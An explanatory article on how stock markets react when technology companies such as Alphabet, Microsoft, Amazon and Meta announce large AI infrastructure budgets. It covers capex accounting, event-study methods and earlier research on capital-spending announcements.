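# How stock markets react when technology companies announce large AI infrastructure budgets

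## What is an AI infrastructure budget, and why would it move a share price?

An AI infrastructure budget is the amount a company plans to spend in a year on data centres, chips, power equipment and other long-lived assets, with AI computing accounting for most of the growth in that spending. Listed technology companies usually announce these budgets with their quarterly results, and their share prices often rise or fall sharply within hours. In the last week of October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after reporting its results, while Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in evening trading after its own report, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Each company had spent more than $45 billion on such assets in the previous three months.

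The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their spending is unusual even among large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 US firms over ten years and found that the very large technology outlays came from fewer than half a dozen of them, over two years.

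### How a company announces its budget

An AI infrastructure budget covers capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. Each quarter a company reports the capex it has already made. It also gives guidance, which is its public forecast of spending, revenue, margins or profit. The year's capex budget is part of that guidance.

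Meta's results for the second quarter of 2026 show how companies typically announce these budgets. On 29 July, Meta (2026) published a press release with its revenue, profit and cash flow, followed by a short outlook. One sentence of the outlook gave a budget of $130–145 billion in capex for the year, narrowed from $125–145 billion. The call with analysts began at 4:30pm New York time, half an hour after the US exchanges close. Meta did not promise to keep to the budget, and warned in the same release that results could differ materially from its forecasts and that it had no obligation to update them.

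On the call, executives speak first and then analysts ask questions, as they did on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Some companies reveal their budgets only during the call. Chittum reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts on the October call that capex for calendar 2026 would reach about $170 billion. Within an hour or two, investors may therefore learn the new budget, the revenue forecast and the earnings surprise, which is reported profit minus the profit analysts had forecast. Some trade that evening, and the rest trade when the exchanges open the next morning.

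Companies often revise their budgets during the year. Meta began 2026 with a range of $115–135 billion and had reached $135–145 billion by October, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Amazon announced $200 billion in February and raised it to $220 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Some revisions are easy to miss. When Meta "narrowed" its range in July, it kept the same top and lifted the bottom by $5 billion, which raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion.

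### How large the budgets are, and what they count

By the end of October 2026 the four hyperscalers together planned to spend $720–740 billion over the year.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | First plan for 2026 | Plan at end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $200bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | about $91bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | – | – | about $170bn |
| Meta | about $70bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |

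Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figures do not line up with the others'. Alphabet's total for 2025 follows from the quarterly figures and growth rates in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). It fits the $91–93 billion that the company forecast in October 2025. That month, Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) put Alphabet's 2024 spending at $52.5 billion, so its budget has almost quadrupled in two years.

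Totals for the whole industry depend on which companies are included. Gerut reported that analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global put technology infrastructure spending at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a widely repeated figure of $828 billion for 2026, which uses the top of every range and includes up to $88 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceX as well as spending by the four hyperscalers. In February, *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (Buchbinder, 2026) gave a total of a little over $600 billion for the four plus the software company Oracle, using financial years that end in different months. Because these sources count different things, the difference between one source's total and another's doesn't measure growth.

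Not all of the money goes to AI. D'Innocenzio noted that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Most of it is for the cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October call.

Leases also complicate these figures. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment roughly in instalments, and Meta counts the principal it repays on such leases as capex. These repayments made up just under $1 billion of the $31.1 billion it reported for the second quarter of 2026. Its budget for the previous year also included them (Meta, 2025). Amazon's figure, by contrast, is for cash capex. Rent on ordinary leases counts as a running cost rather than capex, so a company that rents a data centre from a developer will show a smaller budget than one that builds the same thing. A yearly budget also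 leaves out what a company has committed to spend in later years. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet disclosed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, more than five times its capex plan for 2026.

### One data centre in the accounts

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. The servers cost $6 billion, and the building, power supply and networking cost $4 billion. (Alphabet's planned spending splits in about the same proportions, according to S&P Global (2026).) The company pays all of it in the year before the site opens. The servers last five years and everything else lasts twenty.

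The company spends the cash in the year it builds the site, but its profit does not change that year because it has exchanged $10 billion of cash for property of equal value. Once the site opens, accountants spread the cost over the years of use. This yearly charge, called depreciation, is $1.2 billion for the servers and $0.2 billion for everything else.

| Before any revenue or running costs | Building year | Each of years 1–5 | Each of years 6–20 |
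|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on cash | −$10bn | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on profit | 0 | −$1.4bn | −$0.2bn |

Both rows add up to $10 billion. But for the first year or so, the spending shows up as a large cash outflow without reducing profit. To keep profit from falling in years 1 to 5, the data centre has to bring in at least $1.4 billion a year more than it costs to run.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta had operating cash flow of $31.9 billion, bought $30.1 billion of property and equipment and repaid $1.0 billion on finance leases, which left free cash flow of $0.8 billion. Its net profit for the quarter was $15.8 billion. Most of the gap between profit and free cash flow comes from timing, since depreciation and amortisation (the same kind of charge,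 for intangible assets) reduced profit by only $6.4 billion.

The pattern was starker at Alphabet in the third quarter. Its operating income rose 30%, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment and charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Other items also reduced free cash flow. Rijo calculated that the combined cash effect of changes in inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items was $21.2 billion worse than a year earlier. When a company reports a fall in free cash flow, AI spending can therefore explain less of it than headlines suggest.

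Depreciation will catch up with capex, though Alphabet's depreciation was only 49% higher than a year before while its capex was 114% higher. Chips bought this autumn will reduce a company's profit until about 2031 if they last five years. This matters most where the assets wear out fast. About three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, Hood said on the call, as reported by 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*.

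### What the share price should do

To judge whether the data centre was worth building, an investor has to look beyond the cash drain and the depreciation and compare its cost with the cash it will bring in, allowing for the wait. Investors convert future cash into today's value using the discount rate, which is the yearly return they demand. At 10%, $1.10 due in a year is worth $1 now. A project's net present value (NPV) is today's value of its future cash, minus its cost.

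Suppose the $10 billion data centre brings in $2.2 billion a year after running costs, and the company sells the building after five years for its book value of $3 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, that cash is worth about $10.8 billion today, so the NPV is $0.8 billion. At 12%, it is worth about $9.6 billion, so the NPV is minus $0.4 billion. Reported profit is $0.8 billion a year in both cases. A project can add to profit every year and still leave shareholders worse off if they could have earned more elsewhere at the same risk.

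A company's share price should already reflect the projects that investors know about. When it announces spending they did not expect, the textbook rule is:

*percentage change in share price = NPV of the unexpected spending ÷ market value of the company*

Take a company worth $2 trillion that adds $20 billion to its budget, to investors' complete surprise.

| Present value of the projects' future cash | NPV | Change in share price |
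|---|---|---|
| 120% of cost ($24bn) | +$4bn | +0.2% |
| 100% of cost ($20bn) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of cost ($10bn) | −$10bn | −0.5% |

These are tiny movements. Even if the company wasted the entire $20 billion, its shares should fall by just 1%. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October, by Chittum's figures, more than twice everything it planned to spend in 2026. Wasted spending could explain a loss that large only if investors expected it to continue for many more years. Alphabet had also missed revenue and earnings forecasts the same evening, which explains a large part of the fall. Still, if any hyperscaler's budget moves its share price by several per cent, investors must be inferring something from it that goes well beyond the year's extra spending.

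The rule also covers only the unexpected part of a budget. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast capex of $175–185 billion, when analysts expected an average of about $115 billion on one count and $119.5 billion on another, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Measured from the midpoint, the surprise was $60–65 billion. In July the company raised its range from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. The midpoint rose by $15 billion, but the surprise was closer to $12 billion because analysts had already moved to $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global. Meta's October range had a midpoint of $140 billion, almost exactly what analysts expected, so under the rule that revision should not have moved the share price.

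Even a correctly measured surprise can mislead, because it is in dollars, not computing power. Microsoft's September-quarter capex included higher prices for memory and storage. If a budget rises only because components cost more, the company gets no extra servers for the money, and the increase reduces NPV by its full amount. Spending can also fall short of forecasts because of delays, without any decision to invest less. Microsoft spent less in the same quarter than analysts had predicted, which Hood attributed partly to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers.

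### Rival explanations for the reaction

The simplest explanation is that managers expect the new data centres to earn more than the discount rate, investors believe them, and the share price rises by the NPV. Researchers often look for companies with good projects using Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. A high q suggests that investors see good opportunities. Replacement cost is hard to know, so Yu and colleagues use the assets' book value instead.

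A budget may also signal strong demand, since managers see orders and waiting lists before outsiders do and have little reason to buy chips that nobody wants to rent. On this view, a higher budget raises the share price because investors infer that the company's existing business is stronger than they thought, and the rise can be far larger than the NPV of the new spending. Executives encourage this interpretation. Hood said that Microsoft's demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the $220 billion by predicting growth of more than 40% at AWS in both 2027 and 2028. An executive who was overspending would say much the same, so the strength of the signal depends on how much investors trust the executive.

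Investors may instead suspect that managers are wasting spare cash. The economist Michael Jensen set out this argument in 1986 as the free cash flow hypothesis. He argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it rather than return it to shareholders, because a bigger company brings them more power and pay. If so, an unexpected increase in the budget should push the share price down. Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive NPV, which differs from the accounting figure above. A company could therefore report negative free cash flow, as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did in the third quarter of 2026, and still be wasting its operating cash on bad projects.

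Sensible managers can still end up in an arms race. Imagine that a company spends $20 billion on AI to stop customers worth $25 billion from leaving for a rival. The spending is sensible because its NPV is $5 billion compared with losing those customers. But it brings in no new revenue, so its NPV is minus $20 billion compared with a world in which neither company had started. The share price falls if investors had assumed there would be no race, and doesn't move if they had already priced in the cost. The order of events in early 2026 at least looked like a race. Meta announced its budget, Alphabet followed about a week later with a larger one, and Amazon announced the largest within 24 hours of Alphabet's report, according to Buchbinder.

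Finally, a budget for good projects may still lower the share price if the money is too expensive to raise. A company that has used up its own cash must borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet did on a large scale in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders ask for higher interest as debt grows, and a sale of new shares may make investors wonder whether managers think the price is too high. If $20 billion of projects have an NPV of plus $2 billion but raising the money costs existing shareholders $3 billion, the price should fall. Jensen, however, would have seen a benefit in the borrowing, because a company that owes interest has less cash to waste.

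The explanations also differ on what should happen when a company unexpectedly cuts its budget.

| Explanation | Unexpected increase | Unexpected cut |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects | Rises | Falls, because the company gives up projects worth more than they cost |
| Signal of strong demand | Rises, perhaps a lot | Falls, perhaps a lot, because orders must be weakening |
| Waste of spare cash | Falls | Rises, above all if shareholders get the money |
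| Arms race | Falls or does not change | Falls if one company cuts alone and loses customers; rises if all of them cut |
| Costly outside funding | Falls | Rises, unless the cut reveals that lenders have refused |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company at the same time, and a modest fall in the share price fits three of the five. Budget cuts would help distinguish an arms race from simple waste, because a company that cuts spending while its rivals don't should lose value in an arms race but gain value if the spending was wasteful. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta only revised their budgets upwards in 2026.

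## How is the market's reaction to an announcement measured?

Researchers measure the reaction with an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return it would probably have had without the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to a 1933 study of stock splits, and its present form dates from the late 1960s. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with event study results in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000. They consider the method reliable for returns measured over a few days but advise much more caution over a year or longer.

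### The steps of an event study

Researchers first establish when investors learned the news. If a company publishes its results after the exchanges close, researchers measure the return from that day's close to the next day's close.

The researcher then chooses the event window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. A longer window catches slow reactions, but it also lets in unrelated news. Kothari and Warner calculated how much a longer window reduces the chance of detecting an effect for shares of average volatility. If an event moves prices by 10% on a single known day, a sample of six companies is enough to detect it practically every time. If the same 10% is spread over six months, even a sample of 200 is enough only 65% of the time. The window's starting time matters too. Alphabet reported on the evening of 28 October 2026, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision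 was due the same day, so a window that opened that morning would cover both.

Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves. The usual tool is the market model:

*R = a + b × M + e*

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return when the index does not move. The slope b, known as beta, is the number of per cent the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. The last term, e, is whatever the index leaves unexplained. Researchers fit this line to earlier days, so that the event itself cannot influence the estimates. MacKinlay uses the 250 trading days before the window, which is about a year. The standard formulas are:

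*b = covariance of R and M ÷ variance of M*

*a = average R − b × average M*

The researcher then uses a, b and the actual returns from the event window to compute the abnormal return (AR) for each day. The sum of the daily ARs over the window is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

*AR = R − (a + b × M)*

*CAR = sum of the daily ARs in the window*

A single CAR includes everything else that happened to the company on those days, so researchers average over many announcements and test the average against chance. If σ is the standard deviation of one announcement's CAR and the N announcements are independent of one another, then:

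*standard error = σ ÷ √N*

*t = average CAR ÷ standard error*

If the announcements had no effect on average, t would fall between −1.96 and +1.96 about 95% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result outside that range statistically significant.

MacKinlay's example shows the method at its best. He took 600 quarterly earnings announcements from the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and grouped them by how far profits differed from forecasts. When profits beat forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the day was 0.97%, more than nine times its standard error of 0.10 points. When profits fell short by more than 2.5%, it was −0.68%. The next day's averages were 0.25% and −0.20%, probably because some companies had reported after the close. He had hundreds of announcements and a clear measure of what investors expected, and neither is easy to get for AI budgets.

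### An invented example

Suppose a company announces a larger AI infrastructure budget one evening, along with its quarterly results. Its beta is 1.2 and a is zero. The next day the market falls 1.5% and the company's shares fall 7%.

*expected return = 0 + 1.2 × (−1.5%) = −1.8%*

*abnormal return = −7% − (−1.8%) = −5.2%*

On an ordinary day, this share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%. A move of −5.2% is then 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and if returns follow a bell curve, a move at least that large in either direction happens about once in 100 days. But on the day after the company's quarterly results, the standard deviation is 5%, because much more news comes out. The same move is then only slightly more than one standard deviation, and one at least as large would happen on about three in ten of those days.

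The share rarely moves this far without news, so something in the evening's announcements very likely caused the fall. But it often moves this far after results, whether or not the budget has changed, so the fall is weak evidence that the budget was the cause. Kothari and Warner warn that researchers who estimate σ from ordinary days will find significant results too often. Researchers usually correct for this by estimating σ from the spread of abnormal returns across the announcements.

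An error in beta is a smaller worry. The market's expected return on a typical day is only about 0.05%, so even a badly wrong beta barely changes a one-day result. The error matters more when the market moves sharply. If the true beta in the example were 1.5, the abnormal return would be −4.75% instead of −5.2%.

### Budgets arrive with other news

Alphabet and Microsoft both reported earnings on 28 October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). The figures below, with analysts' forecasts in brackets, come from *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026).

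| | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn ($128.2bn) | $92.3bn ($90.6bn) |
| Earnings per share | $2.12 ($2.99–3.02) | $4.89, adjusted (lower) |
| Cloud business | Revenue of $30.7bn ($29.1bn) | Azure growth of 48% (lower) |
| Capex in the quarter | $51.4bn ($55.8bn) | $39.4bn in cash ($45.9bn) |
| Share price that evening | −9.3% | +2.8% |

罗 suggests that Microsoft's lower capex eased investors' worries about AI spending. That may be right, but Alphabet's shares fell by more than 9% even though its capex was also below forecast. Alphabet also kept its 2026 budget unchanged, said that capex would rise substantially in 2027, and missed forecasts for total revenue, search revenue and YouTube advertising. An event study of that evening gives only one abnormal return per company, so it can't show how much each of these items contributed.

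The standard remedy is a regression across many announcements:

*AR = c₀ + c₁ × capex surprise + c₂ × earnings surprise + c₃ × revenue guidance surprise + error*

Here c₁ estimates how much the share price responds to unexpected capex when the other news is the same. The surprises tend to move together because strong demand for cloud computing raises both revenue forecasts and budgets. When two surprises nearly always occur together, a regression can't estimate their separate effects precisely. Also, if investors treat a higher budget as a sign of strong demand, controlling for revenue guidance removes part of that signal, so c₁ will be lower than the budget's full effect.

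The earnings surprise is also hard to measure. Alphabet's earnings per share were almost 30% below forecast, but 罗 attributes the fall in its profit mainly to an $8.7 billion loss that quarter on its investments in other companies. A researcher who controlled for that figure would overstate how badly Alphabet's own business did, and might then credit the budget with supporting the share price.

Researchers can also drop announcements that came with other news. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, repeated their tests without such announcements, which made up 36% of their industrial sample. Dropping them may matter less in large samples. *Confounders in Event Studies* describes work by Sorescu, Warren and Ertekin (2017) on 3,982 US companies, in which doing so made no significant difference over three-day windows. But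 unrelated news tends to average out only if it is good as often as it is bad, and there is no reason to expect that of the financial results that accompany AI budgets. Hyperscalers also usually announce their budgets with their results, so dropping these cases would leave almost no announcements to study.

Researchers can sometimes use evening share prices to separate the reaction to a budget from the reaction to the company's results. When Microsoft publishes its results shortly after 4pm and gives its capex guidance only on the call, a researcher can compare the share price just before and just after the guidance. This does not work for Meta, which put its July budget in the same press release as its profits. Evening prices also come from relatively few trades and can change a lot by the next day. Alphabet was down 9.3% in one evening report, but its loss had grown to almost 13% within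 a day, so an evening window would have missed more than a quarter of the fall. MacKinlay doubted that measuring returns over less than a day was worth the complications, although he was writing in 1997, when such data were harder to use.

### Investors have usually guessed part of the news

Since only the unexpected part of a budget should move the share price, researchers have to measure the surprise. To compare companies of different sizes, they can divide it by market value:

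*capex surprise = (midpoint of new budget − analysts' average forecast) ÷ market value*

McConnell and Muscarella had no such forecasts and assumed that investors expected no change from the previous budget. Benefield's *Announcements of changes in capital spending and management ownership of the firm* instead used predictions from Value Line, an investment research firm, and found that they represented investors' expectations no better than that assumption did. Many more analysts now follow the hyperscalers' capex, which should make forecasts a better measure of expectations. But the average forecast can still be out of date by the evening of the announcement, and it doesn't show how much the analysts disagree.

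The forecast and the budget must also count the same things. In July 2026 the data company FactSet estimated hyperscaler capex for the year at nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Comparing the companies' own budgets with that figure could show a shortfall that came only from a difference in definitions. Microsoft's September quarter has the same problem. Its cash capex of $39.4 billion was $6.5 billion below the forecast in the table, but its finance chief gave a wider total of $45.2 billion on the call. If analysts were forecasting that total, the shortfall was less than $1 billion.

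When investors partly anticipate a budget increase, the measured reaction is smaller, even when the forecast is good. Suppose an increase would reduce a company's value by 5%, and investors think it is 80% likely. The price will already have fallen by about 4% before the announcement. If the increase comes, the price falls by only about 1% more, and if it doesn't, the price rises by about 4%. A researcher who looked only at increases would conclude that investors hardly cared, so the sample should also include announcements that leave the budget unchanged.

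One possible fix is to start the window earlier, so that it includes the reaction to any leaked news. In MacKinlay's example, the shares of companies with good earnings news had already gained 1.0% in the 20 trading days before the announcement, almost half of their total gain by the day after it. But an apparent early gain may instead come from a poorly matched benchmark. Companies about to join the S&P 500 also appear to gain value before the announcement, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that investors expected it. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) found that this gain disappeared when they used a benchmark that better matched the shares' earlier behaviour.

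The effect of a spending announcement is easier to isolate in Australia. Brailsford and Yeoh (2004), in *Agency Problems and Capital Expenditure Announcements*, point out that Australian companies rarely publish regular capex plans and usually announce spending in separate releases during the year. This makes the news harder to predict and keeps it apart from earnings. Hyperscalers, by contrast, report on known dates, and investors often hear from one before another. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, reported that Meta's shares fell about 3% early on 22 October 2026 and that Alphabet's dipped too. Alphabet's own results were still six days away, so its price may already have reflected some news about AI spending by the time its event window opened. Moadel blamed Meta's fall on its higher spending outlook, but that outlook was in line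 with analysts' forecasts. Either the forecasts were a poor guide to what investors expected or something else worried them.

### The largest companies are part of the benchmark

The market model treats the index as a measure of everything except the company's own news. That is nearly true for a small company. The hyperscalers, though, are so large that their own news moves the index, and the model then subtracts part of the reaction it is supposed to measure. If a company's share of the index is w and nothing else happens that day:

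*measured abnormal return = true abnormal return × (1 − b × w)*

Suppose a company makes up 8% of the index and has a beta of 1.2. If bad news about the company cuts its share price by 10%, the index falls by 0.8% as a result. The model then predicts a 0.96% fall in the share price, so the measured abnormal return is −9.04% instead of −10%. The error grows if the news also hits similar companies. If others that make up 25% of the index fall by 4% in response, the index loses another 1%, and the measured abnormal return shrinks to −7.84%.

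On the day Meta's shares fell, the Nasdaq Composite index had its steepest one-day drop since June, according to EconoTimes. Subtracting the index's drop from Meta's would hide part of the market's reaction if worries about AI spending that began with Meta's report caused much of the index's drop. Subtracting it is correct if the drop had other causes, but the index return alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

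Researchers can instead build a benchmark without the large technology companies. This keeps the company's own news out of the benchmark, but the benchmark also misses many of the movements that technology shares have in common. If rising interest rates push all technology shares down, a benchmark of banks, retailers and oil companies may hardly move, and researchers will measure a large negative abnormal return for a technology company that announced nothing.

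Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other shares whose past returns closely match the company's. They re-examined a study of political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market moved by more than 6% on several of the event days. Standard methods had found large effects on connected companies' share prices, but these disappeared with synthetic controls. For short windows with effectively random timing, the two approaches gave similar answers. Earnings dates are set in advance, which helps with timing, but companies decide whether to raise their budgets based on conditions that also move the market. A synthetic control for Microsoft would also probably rely on shares of other cloud companies and chipmakers, whose prices may respond to Microsoft's budget and so distort the comparison.

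### Several companies report on the same evening

The formula for the standard error assumes that announcements are independent. When two companies report on the same evening, any news about AI that moves both shares gets counted twice. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, give a correction. For groups of g companies that share an event day, with an average correlation of r between their abnormal returns, it amounts to:

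*standard error = (σ ÷ √N) × √(1 + (g − 1) × r)*

Even a small r makes false positives more common when many companies share one date. If r is 0.05, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of about 10% with ten companies and over 40% with 100. Hyperscalers report in much smaller groups, but their abnormal returns are probably more correlated, since they buy similar chips and sell similar services. If three report together and r is 0.3, the standard error rises by about 26%. Excluding technology companies from the benchmark increases r, because it leaves their shared movements in the abnormal returns.

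The simplest remedy is to average the returns of companies that reported on the same evening and treat the result as one observation. Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, found that this reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and proposed a corrected test with more power.

Studies that compare heavy spenders with light spenders around one date can also mislead, because other news that day may affect the two groups differently. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found that such tests can give false positives nearly 50% of the time at a threshold meant to allow 1%. Grouping companies by industry when calculating standard errors did not solve the problem. The researchers recommend checking how often the two groups differed by as much on earlier days without an event.

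### What a small sample can detect

With a standard deviation of 5%, the average reaction across 140 independent announcements has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for 15 announcements. The four hyperscalers publish a total of 16 quarterly reports a year, so it takes them almost a year to produce 15 announcements and almost nine years to produce 140.

The table gives the chance of a statistically significant result when the true average effect is 1% or 2%. The first two rows come from MacKinlay, and the third applies his formula to a standard deviation of 5%.

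| Standard deviation | 15 events, 1% effect | 15 events, 2% effect | 140 events, 1% effect | 140 events, 2% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 16% | 49% | 84% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | 66% | almost 100% |

A study of 15 earnings evenings would miss a true effect of 1% about seven times out of eight, so readers could conclude little from a null result about whether investors care about AI budgets. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the average abnormal return has to exceed about 2.5% to count as significant, so a study that did detect the 1% effect would report it as at least two and a half times its real size.

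The NPV rule predicts even smaller effects, such as the 0.5% fall for a $2 trillion company that spends an extra $20 billion on poor projects. A researcher would need about 780 independent announcements, or 49 years of reports from the four hyperscalers, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of that size. Halving the standard deviation, with intraday prices or good controls, would cut that to about 12 years. Adding smaller companies would enlarge the sample faster, but their investors may react differently to AI budgets than Microsoft's or Alphabet's do.

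## How did share prices respond to capital spending before the AI boom?

Before the AI boom, the shares of industrial companies usually rose a little when managers announced more capital spending and fell when they announced less. But over the next few years, the companies that had increased their spending most tended to do worse than similar, more cautious companies.

### Budget announcements from 1975 to 1981

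McConnell and Muscarella collected 658 announcements by companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges. They included only company-wide spending plans, leaving out single projects, acquisitions and plans covering several years. Industrial companies made 547 of the announcements and public utilities, such as electricity and telephone companies, made 111. The sample covered 285 industrial companies and 72 utilities. They measured the share price reaction over two days, the day a newspaper or trade journal printed the plan and the day before, when the company had usually released it.

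| Announcement | Number | Average two-day return | Returns above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial company, increase | 427 | +1.21% | 62% |
| Industrial company, cut | 120 | −1.52% | 21% |
| Utility, increase | 83 | −0.09% | 41% |
| Utility, cut | 28 | −0.13% | 32% |

These returns include the industrial shares' normal gain, which was just under 0.2% in a typical two-day period. Subtracting it leaves abnormal returns of about 1.0% for increases and −1.7% for cuts. Both abnormal returns are more than six standard errors from zero, and the market model gave nearly identical results. When McConnell and Muscarella excluded announcements that came with other company news, the industrial returns were slightly larger, at +1.30% for increases and −1.75% for cuts.

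McConnell and Muscarella concluded that managers were choosing projects with a positive net present value. If managers had mainly wanted bigger companies, share prices should have fallen when they announced spending increases and risen when they announced cuts.

Utilities provided a second test because US regulators were supposed to set their prices so that they earned roughly the return investors required and no more. New investment would then have a net present value (NPV) of about zero, so announcing it should not affect the share price, and it didn't. If managers had only wanted to make their utilities bigger, they could still have found bad projects, and share prices would have fallen.

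But the results would look the same if investors had treated a higher budget as a sign of strong demand. McConnell and Muscarella accepted that they couldn't rule this out. They argued against it because higher budgets should also be a sign of strong demand at utilities, yet utility shares hardly moved. However, a regulator who holds a utility's return close to the required level also limits what shareholders gain from strong demand, so utility shares should react little under either explanation.

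McConnell and Muscarella also found that larger budget changes did not reliably produce larger share-price reactions, even after adjusting for the company's market value. This fits poorly with the NPV explanation. They pointed out that companies differ in how profitable their projects are and how long the profits last, which could hide the relationship. The relationship would also be hard to detect if investors cared mainly about whether managers were optimistic enough to spend more.

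The study's main weakness is its assumption that investors expected no change in the budget. Almost four in five of the industrial announcements were increases, so investors had good reason to expect one. If a company raised its budget by 5% when investors expected 15%, the announcement was a disappointment, but the study counted it as an unexpected increase. Such errors mix good news with bad and usually pull the average towards zero, so the true reaction of industrial shares to a surprise was probably larger than 1%. The problem is more serious for the utilities, because the errors could have hidden a real reaction. Adjusting the expected budget for inflation made little difference to the results.

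The assumption may also help explain why cuts moved prices more than increases did. Cuts were rarer, so they probably surprised investors more.

Oil and gas companies were an exception. Shares fell 0.55% on average when companies raised budgets that were mainly for exploration and development, mostly of oil and gas fields, but rose 1.80% when the increases were for general plant and equipment. Shares rose 1.49% on average after the nine cuts to exploration budgets, though nine is too few to rule out chance. McConnell and Muscarella suggested that taxes and limits on dividends might have pushed oil companies into drilling too much. Two colleagues suggested that investors might instead have taken the larger budgets as a sign that drilling had become more expensive, or that existing reserves were smaller than they had thought. In either case, the shares would fall even if the new wells were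 worth drilling.

Share prices rose 2.27% on the 55 spending increases that combined exploration with general plant and equipment, more than for any other type. This also counts against the idea that investors simply disliked drilling. With seven types of spending to compare, however, one or two odd results are likely, and McConnell and Muscarella urged caution in interpreting them.

### Growth prospects, spare cash and size

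An average gain of 1% can include large gains at some companies and losses at others. In McConnell and Muscarella's sample, shares did not rise at 38% of the industrial companies that announced increases in capital spending. Later researchers tried to work out which companies investors rewarded.

Chung, Wright and Charoenwong (1998) grouped companies by Tobin's q. Shares of high-q companies rose when the companies announced more spending, and shares of low-q companies fell, according to a summary by Brailsford and Yeoh. Chen and Ho (1997) also found gains for high-q companies in Singapore, but no clear reaction for low-q ones.

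Brailsford and Yeoh themselves studied 170 announcements by Australian companies between July 1995 and December 1997. Most concerned a particular investment, such as a pipeline upgrade or a new mine. Across all of them, the average abnormal return over 11 days was 0.4%, indistinguishable from zero. Brailsford and Yeoh then sorted the companies by market value divided by book value, a simpler measure similar to q. The quarter with the highest ratios gained 5.5%, the quarter with the lowest lost 4.2%, and the two middle quarters hardly moved. This pattern fits a theory by John and Mishra (1990), in which higher investment is good news at a growing company, bad news at a declining one and little news either way at a mature one.

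To check whether companies with high ratios would have done better in those weeks anyway, Brailsford and Yeoh looked at the same companies a year earlier, in periods without announcements, and found no such gap. The 11-day figures still overstate how sharply investors reacted to the announcements. In the two hours before and after the announcements, the top quarter gained 1.0% and the bottom quarter lost 1.6%. Most of the gap opened earlier or later, when leaks, slower trading or other news could have contributed.

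Jensen's free cash flow hypothesis concerns both spare cash and growth prospects, so Brailsford and Yeoh split their sample by both to test it. Shenoy and Vafeas, in *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, did the same for 351 announcements by US companies. They also assumed that investors expected no change in spending, and excluded announcements that came with other news. Across the whole US sample, shares rose 0.21% when companies announced increases, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and fell 0.79% when they announced cuts.

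| Type of company | Australian spending, 11 days | US increases, 2 days | US cuts, 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth, high cash flow | −2.0% | +0.56% | +1.20% |
| Low growth, low cash flow | −1.8% | +0.15% | −1.33% |
| High growth, high cash flow | +3.9% | +0.10% | −0.67% |
| High growth, low cash flow | +1.7% | +0.15% | −0.45% |

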